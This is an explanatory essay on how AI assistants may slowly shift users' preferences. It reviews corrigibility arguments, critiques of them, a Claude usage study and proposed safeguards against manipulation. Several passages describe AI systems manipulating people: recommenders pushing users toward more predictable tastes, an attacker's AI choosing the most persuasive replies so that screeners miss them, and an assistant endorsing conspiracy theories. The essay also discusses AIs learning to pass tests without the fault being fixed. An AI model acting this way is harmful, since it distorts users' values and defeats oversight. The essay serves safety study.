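### Christiano's basin of attraction

In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to expect small errors to shrink instead of building up. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. An ordinary agent with a slightly wrong idea of its overseer's preferences would build successors with the same wrong idea. A corrigible agent would want its successors to share the overseer's actual preferences, because it knows that its own idea of them is approximate and that the overseer would like a more accurate one.

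Designers therefore only have to get the preferences close enough for the AI to help with the rest, and many different starting points then lead to the same place. Christiano compares such systems to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, whereas pessimists picture them on a balance beam. He admits that this is a simplification, since some small changes to an AI could still knock it off course. But he expects a corrigible system to keep correcting any drift in its values that is too small to destroy its corrigibility.

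A corrigible assistant could do all this and still pass every monthly review in the example. It tries to correct any gap between its results and what the woman wants, but there is never a gap to correct. Her problem is that her own values drift, and Christiano's argument is about drift in the AI's values.

He does have an answer to deliberate manipulation. The corrigible AI he describes acts on people's short-term preferences, which include not being misled. He thinks that if it considered an action because it would manipulate her, it could easily predict that she would object. That would rule out an assistant that mentions rain to get easier requests, but it might not rule out one that does so out of habit, because nothing in that assistant's reasoning aims at changing her.

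### Whether the overseer's judgement stays sound

Wei Dai (2022) once found Christiano's argument persuasive but questions it in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* Dai points out that an overseer and her AI together form a larger system, which may pursue a distorted version of what she really values. She may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against her beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with her. She may also make innocent mistakes in new situations, for example about how to treat messages that an AI has optimised to persuade her. A corrigible AI would help her act on the resulting judgements.

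This would turn out well only if human values had their own basin of attraction, meaning that people who start with distorted values tend to arrive at sound ones. Dai leaves open whether such a basin exists. If it does, he adds, an AI that tried to learn human values directly could rely on it too, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

His objection assumes that people can be wrong about their own values, which some philosophers deny. A commenter on Dai's post raises a version of the worry that depends less on that assumption. Over generations, people and a corrigible AI might take many steps that each seem reasonable to everyone alive at the time, and end up somewhere that people today would find appalling. Wherever they settled would seem fine to them, since otherwise they would still be correcting it.

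The commenter suggests breaking ties by steering towards futures in which people could still survive as hunter-gatherers. That would count against a population that only stimulated the pleasure centres of its brains. It would not help in the woman's case, because she is about as likely to survive in the wild in December as in January.

Another commenter is more hopeful, arguing that people are less likely to be mistaken about broad principles of reasoning than about particular values, so a careful process might remove mistakes faster than it introduced new ones. Dai doubts that humanity will be careful enough, because hardly anyone is working on how to carry out such a process.

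Dai and Christiano have also discussed who the overseer is. Christiano said that in his plan for training AI, some people teach the AI to reason corrigibly, and the finished AI then helps a user get what she really wants. Developers can select and train the teachers carefully, but they cannot replace the user with a trained supervisor, because the AI is meant to serve her preferences. Dai replied that the basin argument had mentioned only one person, who trained the AI, received its help and supplied the preferences. Christiano said he usually pictured the teacher as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. He expected the engineers' imperfect motives to make the AI imperfectly corrigible to the user.

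One advantage of separating the roles is that the engineers' preferences haven't drifted with the woman's, so they could in principle notice the change when she cannot. But they would have to examine how she changed over the year instead of reading her excellent ratings, and their employer may be content with a customer who asks for films.

### What repeated testing can find

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) doubts that even the AI's own errors would reliably shrink. He treats the basin as a way of describing ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find faults and fix them. He uses the analogy of a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake tests reveal leaks, which are easy to fix, but not rust, sea life or the force of large waves,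 so the builder has to work out in advance how the ocean differs.

Gillen thinks that AI developers are in a worse position than the shipbuilder. They can train an AI to stop a bad behaviour they have noticed, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or just taught the AI to pass the test. A cooperative AI can give only limited help, because it too must guess how it will behave in conditions it hasn't encountered. Gillen concludes that this way of building advanced AI is almost certain to fail.

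In the discussion of Gillen's post, a reader asks why an AI could not notice that it was starting to change, and warn its developers. The reader points out that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with doubts along the way. Gillen grants that some changes might be gradual enough for this, but expects many to be too quick or too messy to catch.

His forecast depends on his estimate of how many hidden faults an AI could have, and others may reasonably estimate fewer. The point about testing is easier to accept, and it also applies to drift in people. A company that tests an assistant for a week can find rude answers and false statements, but it will not see a change in people's preferences that takes a year.

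### People who did not change with her

The woman's friends are better placed than she is to notice the change, because they remember what she was like in January and may use another assistant or none. If one friend's preference also moves towards staying in, but only half as fast, then by the seventh month the woman's weekends will be more than 0.3 from what the friend would want, and the friend will have reason to say something. If the friend's preference moves as fast as hers, neither of them will ever have reason to.

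Outsiders can therefore correct drift only if they have not drifted the same way. If an assistant nudged everyone towards a less active life, there would gradually be fewer people left who might object. Flattery would be less of a problem in this respect, because many people would still disagree with one another. The person who has drifted must also be willing to listen. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on how persuasive systems might affect society, warns that people may shut out views unlike their own because they fear that somebody else's AI is manipulating them. Someone with that fear could take a friend's concern as an attempt at persuasion.

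In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that checks on a larger scale will weaken too, as institutions come to rely less on people. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work. A government funded by taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. If AI brought in the revenue and did the policing, a government could ignore its citizens more easily. States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent.

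Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture bears most directly on drift, because culture shapes what people want. In the past, habits that badly harmed a community tended to die out with it. They think AI systems could weaken this limit by keeping such habits in circulation themselves. They also expect avoiding AI to become difficult once much of people's entertainment, conversation and public debate runs through it. Fewer people could then compare life with these systems to life without them.

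People also cannot count on one institution to rescue them from another. If a state regulated culture to protect its citizens from AI's influence, it would gain power over how they understood the world.

This is a forecast based on historical analogies, and the dependence it describes still existed when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. They report that labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century and that consumer spending is about 70 percent. Their main concern also differs from preference drift. People could lose the power to act on their preferences without those preferences changing, and they could also stop wanting anything corrected while they still had votes. Drift would be hardest to reverse if both happened, because the few who still objected would have little influence.

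### What time, other people and regret can undo

A change is reversible in principle if it would fade once the influence stopped. The persuasion experiments give some reason to expect this, because most of the effect of a single conversation with an AI had faded after several months. In the retention model, a month without the assistant removes nearly all of the woman's shift if she keeps 90 percent of it from one day to the next, but only about a quarter if she keeps 99 percent.

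A person has to stop using the assistant before her preferences can drift back. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that influence can last without permanent persuasion if people trust one source above others and return to it before the effect wears off. Researchers can measure how the effect fades because their experiments end. Someone who uses an assistant every day has no such end point, so the shift in her preferences could stay at its maximum for years, even though a break from the assistant would undo most of it.

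Other changes will not fade by themselves but can be reversed if someone looks for them, because a diary, a friend or an investigator could give the person a reason to reconsider. The experiments suggest that this works only sometimes, since disclosure led a few more shoppers to give up a promoted book but did not undo the effect of biased autocomplete.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. A Claude model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, then checked for signs that a distortion had happened. The rates for severe cases below come from Anthropic's summary of the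 study, and the user ratings come from a separate sample of conversations in which people had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down.

| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | User ratings where signs appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% | Below average |

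These percentages correspond to roughly 720 conversations about beliefs and 270 about actions. They are estimates because the model's ratings were imperfect. Over 95 percent of the ratings checked were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

The people in the beliefs row had come to accept, for example, conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most said they still held the belief and did not express regret. A model reading the transcripts from the outside could tell that something had gone wrong, but the people themselves could not. The study doesn't show whether a friend or a doctor later changed anyone's mind, because Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation.

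Many of the people in the actions row had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude, and they often regretted it at once. A typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition." This regret is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems, because the method partly guarantees it. The model used regret as one sign that an action had gone against a person's values, so it might have missed someone who sent a similar message and felt fine about it.

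The same problem affects the search for distorted value judgements, which come closest to the woman's case. In the main sample, the method could detect them only if people recognised the harm within the same conversation. Signs of them appeared in the sample with user ratings, and people tended to rate those conversations poorly, which suggests that they had noticed. A person who had come to endorse her new values would not notice a problem. Like the monthly review, the method relies on what people think now, so the absence of cases in the main sample is very weak evidence against unrecoverable drift.

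These conversations also differ from slight, unnoticed influence because the users asked Claude what to do, what to write and who was in the wrong. They seldom pushed back. The woman's assistant, by contrast, could influence her just by putting one option at the top.

Some of the people who might most need an outsider to notice a change in their preferences have few people to turn to. Among conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude, about a quarter came from people whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. For them, the only party able to notice may be the company that holds the transcripts. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage, so the company need not be the only one looking. But a study of usage patterns across millions of conversations would not by itself show a particular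 person that her own preferences had changed.

Finally, some losses are irreversible because of what people did in the meantime. A person who regrets a message an hour later has completely recovered her judgement, but she can't unsend it. Some of the people in the Claude study reported damaged relationships. The evidence for this kind of irreversibility is clearer than for any other, and it can happen without any lasting change in preferences.

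Acting on a drifted preference can also make it harder to reverse. Sharma and colleagues argue that people who act on values that aren't their own may end up in circumstances that reflect those values, and that the effect compounds. They did not measure this, and could not have done so from one week of separate conversations. By December, for example, the woman's walking group may have given her place to someone else or stopped meeting. If she wanted her old weekends back in the spring, she would first have to find new people to walk with.

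## Safeguards that have been proposed

It would have been better to prevent the woman's preferences from drifting. A personal assistant can't be built without models of people, so other proposals accept that an AI system will model people and try to limit how far it changes them.

### Questions that nobody asks

An AI system that asks people what they want may change what they want. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes that the AI instead estimate how a person would react to a question without asking it. The question must be short and must be the first in a given period, such as a week. It can be anything that makes the person consider and judge an issue, including an email or something on television. Armstrong sets these limits so that the AI reflects a person's values and has little chance to change them.

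The proposal is meant to keep small shifts from adding up, at least while the system is learning. In a real interview, a person's hundredth answer may depend on the other 99, but an AI can imagine asking the same person each question without having asked any of the others. The person then has no earlier answer to stay consistent with.

First reactions still aren't neutral. An AI that used only people's first answers to the two questions about reporters would miss the sense of fairness that affected many people's answers once they had considered both questions.

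Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, shows how much a person's answers to hypothetical questions could vary. An imaginary person prices a small violin many times, at different hours and in response to different wordings. The average is about 5.5, but his prices differ between morning, midday and evening, and also depend on whether someone has truthfully described the violin as handmade. The AI could give extra weight to the evening prices because there are fewer of them. It could also try to work out which time of day brings out his real views, or whether he values handmade things or just likes the word. Armstrong would consult the person's meta-preferences, but those may conflict or drift too, so whoever chooses the weights helps determine the price.

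Armstrong expects the answers to contradict each other most on issues that are new to the person, though not to be random. An AI that observed someone for longer might learn general patterns, such as how their valuations vary over the day. But it could ask only one or two real questions about the violin before the person's attitude changed and tainted their later answers. A commenter asks why the later answers should count as the tainted ones, when people usually trust an opinion more after thinking about it.

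Waiting a week also removes little of the influence that has built up over a year. If the woman keeps 99 percent of her shift from one day to the next, 93 percent remains after a week without the assistant. A perfect estimate of her first reaction in December would therefore include nearly all of the shift.

### Penalties for shifting preferences

When a system acts on its estimate of what people want, its suggestions can change what they want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalising a recommender for the changes it causes. Developers would first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it could infer their preferences and predict how these would change under a new recommender. They would then train the new recommender to keep the predicted changes close to changes they consider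 safe.

Carroll and colleagues use two comparisons. One is the preferences a user had at the start. The other is the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which they call natural. The recommender's score for each item a user picks is then

value by her current preferences + value by her initial preferences + value by her natural preferences

A system that gets someone to love something she used to hate scores better on the first term and worse on the second. It also scores worse on the third if she would have kept hating it without the system's influence.

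The researchers tested the penalty on simulated users who were easier to satisfy when they held certain preferences, because those preferences made their choices more predictable. Without the penalty, a recommender that planned ahead drove users away from their initial preferences and concentrated them around one set of the more predictable ones.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
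|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Looks one step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

The penalty clearly reduced the shift. But engagement, the first column of scores, fell by about 30 percent for the recommender that planned ahead. Carroll and colleagues call the overall loss of engagement slight, but few companies would say that of a 30 percent drop. The higher sum is also weak evidence that users were better off, since the penalised systems were trained to maximise it. And the penalised version of the recommender that planned ahead led people to pick items that suited their initial preferences better than their current ones, which is a mild form of the lock-in problem.

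Real developers cannot observe preferences, so they would have to rely on the model's estimates. When the model was used both to train the forward-planning recommender and to score it, the version without a penalty had an estimated sum of 7.17 but a true sum of 3.36. The penalised version had an estimated sum of 15.15 and a true sum of 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly but badly overrated the unpenalised version, which was the one that needed monitoring. A recommender trained on simulated users may do well partly by exploiting mistakes in the simulation.

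This safeguard is meant to stop preferences from being pushed in one direction. Because the penalty applies to the shift itself, it could counter both a slant that a system picked up by accident and one that its objective rewards. It would not affect instructions that an operator adds after training. It also penalises welcome changes if they are missing from the list of safe ones. Random recommendations are a poor guide to how the woman would have spent a year without an assistant. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built their simulation so that a forward-planning system would manipulate people, and that real users may change in more complicated ways.

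### Ignoring rewards that come through changed preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the reason to manipulate people without deciding which preferences are good. A suggestion from the woman's assistant can earn a reward by two routes:

- suggestion → her choice today → reward
- suggestion → her preferences → her later choices → reward

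An AI system's suggestion can affect its score directly, through how much the user likes it, and indirectly, by changing the user's preferences and so how much she likes later suggestions. Ordinary training over a long period counts both effects. A path-specific objective leaves out the indirect effect by scoring each suggestion as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have after some default suggestion.

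In the earlier example of A and B, B outscored A only because the user came to like it. If designers score B as though her probability of clicking on it stayed at 0.5, its score never overtakes A's, and the system has no incentive to shift her preferences toward B.

The calculation leaves out the second route, but suggestions still affect what she likes. Suppose that each showing of A raises her probability of clicking on it by 0.05. The system shows A because she already prefers it, and after six showings the probability has risen from 0.6 to 0.9. Her preference has shifted a long way, although the shift added nothing to the system's score.

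The system may also take advantage of changes it caused by accident. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent on its way to an ice cream. The long route earns 1 point because the ice cream melts, and the short route earns 10, but someone is standing in the way beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one. But if the second agent sometimes acts at random and happens to knock the person in, it then takes the short route. Similarly, the woman's assistant would not mention rain in order to get film requests, but if its remarks led to film requests anyway, it would serve the films.

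Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Preferences also drifted faster when users saw the same topic more often. Accurate recommendations repeat topics in this way, so some of the drift in this simulation came from the recommender's accuracy.

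The method is therefore safe only if people's preferences are stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to change for the worse through influence that has no aim behind it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are influenced from many directions. The autocomplete experiments give some reason to doubt this, since one slanted tool shifted people's opinions within a single session. People who get most of their suggestions from one assistant are also influenced from fewer directions.

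Path-specific objectives address only one reason small influences might push preferences in a consistent direction, the training objective. A slant that all users share, or an operator's instructions, could still do so. Designers would also struggle to calculate the score, because experiments alone generally cannot separate the two routes over more than one step. They would need a simulation or further assumptions about how people change.

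### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* proposes, among other constraints, limiting how far an AI system may shift a person's preferences. It would cap the shift in any single step and set a budget for the total, both measured against how the person's preferences would change under a baseline policy. These limits would cover accidental influence as well as deliberate influence. Of the proposed safeguards, this one most directly addresses the accumulation of small shifts, but the paper offers no experiments to test it.

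A cap on each step is not enough on its own, because small shifts can add up. If the cap is 0.01, a system can shift someone's preferences by 10 over 1,000 steps without breaking the rule. With a total budget of 0.5, the same system would have to stop after 50 steps.

That calculation follows the way Kanwal and Tran describe the cap in words, as a maximum for a single-step shift. Their formula is stricter:

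Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀]) ≤ δ for every t

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at step t, π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy, E is an average over possible outcomes, and d measures distance. The limit δ caps the person's total distance from the baseline at every moment. With δ at 0.01, her preferences could never drift far, but an assistant also could never help her acquire a taste for poetry. The budget adds up Δ over all the steps, so a single shift of 0.1 that lasted a year of daily steps would use up 36.5. A designer would have to choose the kind of limit before choosing any numbers.

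The formula also compares averages, so opposite shifts can cancel out. If an assistant were equally likely to turn the woman into a recluse or into someone who cannot bear an evening alone, her average preference might not change. Armstrong and colleagues' chess agent exploits the same loophole when it swaps its rewards before a fair coin flip.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose the woman's preference moves 1.2 towards home during the year, and the assistant may shift it by at most 0.5 in total. If her preference would have moved 0.2 under the baseline policy, the assistant accounts for a shift of 1.0, which is twice the limit. If it would have moved 1.0 anyway, because a new job left her exhausted, the assistant accounts for 0.2 and is within the limit. The woman and the assistant's suggestions could be the same in both cases.

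A badly chosen baseline can make the budget useless. If developers reset the baseline to her current preferences each month, the assistant would get a new budget each time, and the drift would go unnoticed as easily as it does in her monthly reviews. If they compared the assistant with a rival that had the same slant, they would find no influence to limit. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor. For someone already heading towards addiction, doing nothing would be a poor baseline.

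Developers could estimate a baseline by randomly giving some users a neutral assistant, as in the experiments proposed above. That would show how far the ordinary assistant shifts people on average, but not how much of the budget it had used on one particular woman.

### A trusted assistant that reads messages first

These methods require the developer's cooperation, but a person could also protect herself by having her own AI system examine what other people and systems send her. Christiano has imagined automated systems that read a message before he does and tell him what effect somebody intends it to have. Such a screener could alert her to influence she would otherwise miss, and its standards need not drift with hers.

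Wei Dai objects that slow persuasion can look exactly like ordinary conversation. He imagines an attacker who tells an AI to talk with Christiano, over a very long period if necessary, until Christiano adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends. The AI would avoid anything his filters might flag. Each message could be a reasonable contribution to a discussion of ethics. If a message contained a philosophical mistake, Christiano and his screener might both be unable to find it.

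Christiano replies that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If the attacker's AI can predict that a message will push him towards the ideology, an equally capable screener can predict it too. After several such messages, the screener would detect that the errors were consistently in the same direction.

A hypothetical example shows why the whole series of replies matters. Suppose each natural reply shifts the listener by a random amount, typically 0.01 in either direction, and these effects don't fade. A hundred replies from an honest speaker would usually shift the listener by about 0.1 in either direction. An attacker who drafts five natural replies each time and sends the one that pushes furthest towards an ideology would shift the listener by about 1.2, even though an honest person might have written any of the messages he sent.

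The screener sees only the reply he sent, however, not the four he discarded. Christiano concedes that it might be unable to tell whether the conversation favors the ideology because somebody is selecting the replies or because good reasoning supports it. He thinks this difficulty arises only when the right answer depends on things that other people know and he and his AI do not, or when he wants his AI to defer to a process that involves other people. Many disagreements about values may meet one of these conditions.

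Dai also worries about screeners that work too well. One way to detect manipulation is to model what a person would naturally say and flag departures from it. If someone had honestly changed his mind, his own AI might then warn him that his friends' screeners would flag him for saying so. People would come to depend on the screeners' models for any moral progress, and if those models were bad, people might no longer trust one another enough to improve them. Christiano prefers to judge what a message does to the reader instead of guessing whether the sender has been compromised.

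Both men are discussing an attack from outside, but the woman's drift probably comes from her own assistant. She would need a second system to screen its suggestions, preferably from a different developer, because a screener with the same slant would not flag them. Warning her might not be enough, since warnings about biased autocomplete had no measurable effect. The screener might have to rewrite or reorder the suggestions, which would also influence her.

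### The European ban on manipulative AI

A law can restrain a company even when its customers are content. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission adopted guidelines on the ban two days later. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes them as non-binding.

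According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act prohibits a technique only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and a plausible causal link must connect all of these. A company can break the rule without intending to manipulate anybody. But the guidelines require a substantial impact on behaviour, so a minor influence is not enough. One of their examples of acceptable practice is a music platform that detects users' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too much depressing music.

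No single suggestion to the woman would come close to meeting these conditions, so an investigator would have to treat the whole year as one practice. The guidelines partly support this, because they count cumulative effects, duration and reversibility when assessing how serious a harm is. The investigator would still need a baseline to show what the woman would have decided without the assistant. They would also have to persuade a regulator that quiet weekends have significantly harmed her, even though she says she enjoys them.

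In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised the European Parliament's draft for covering behaviour but not preferences. They pointed out that a system might distort what someone wants now and affect her behaviour only much later, and proposed an express ban on manipulating preferences. The final Act still refers to behaviour. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers subliminal techniques that influence how people form values and opinions, which narrows the gap somewhat. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that criterion highly subjective and potentially hard to apply. The ban also still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, so it probably wouldn't cover a change in preferences that has not yet led to a harmful decision and isn't likely to.

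### A developer's threshold for manipulation

Some companies set their own capability thresholds for adding safeguards to a model. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this level covers models with powerful manipulative capabilities that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts.

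Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still treats manipulation as a form of misuse that could cause large-scale harm. Its manipulation threshold was therefore not written for an assistant that slowly shifts its users' preferences without anyone misusing it. The framework also introduces lower thresholds, called "Tracked Capability Levels", for significant risks that appear before a model reaches a critical level. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI research, and misalignment, but not manipulation.

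The tests behind the threshold would probably not detect such an assistant either. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) calls the threshold exploratory and describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants. The researchers measured people's attitudes before and after they interacted with an AI, which in some conditions was explicitly instructed to manipulate them. Success in one domain did not predict success in another, and the AI was least effective on health. This design can reveal a model that manipulates people strongly in one session, but a bias that takes months to have an effect would look harmless.

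If a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind will consider what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. This reasoning works for fraud, because a fraudster could use another company's model, but it works less well for gradual drift in preferences, which is harder to correct when everybody's assistant pushes the same way.
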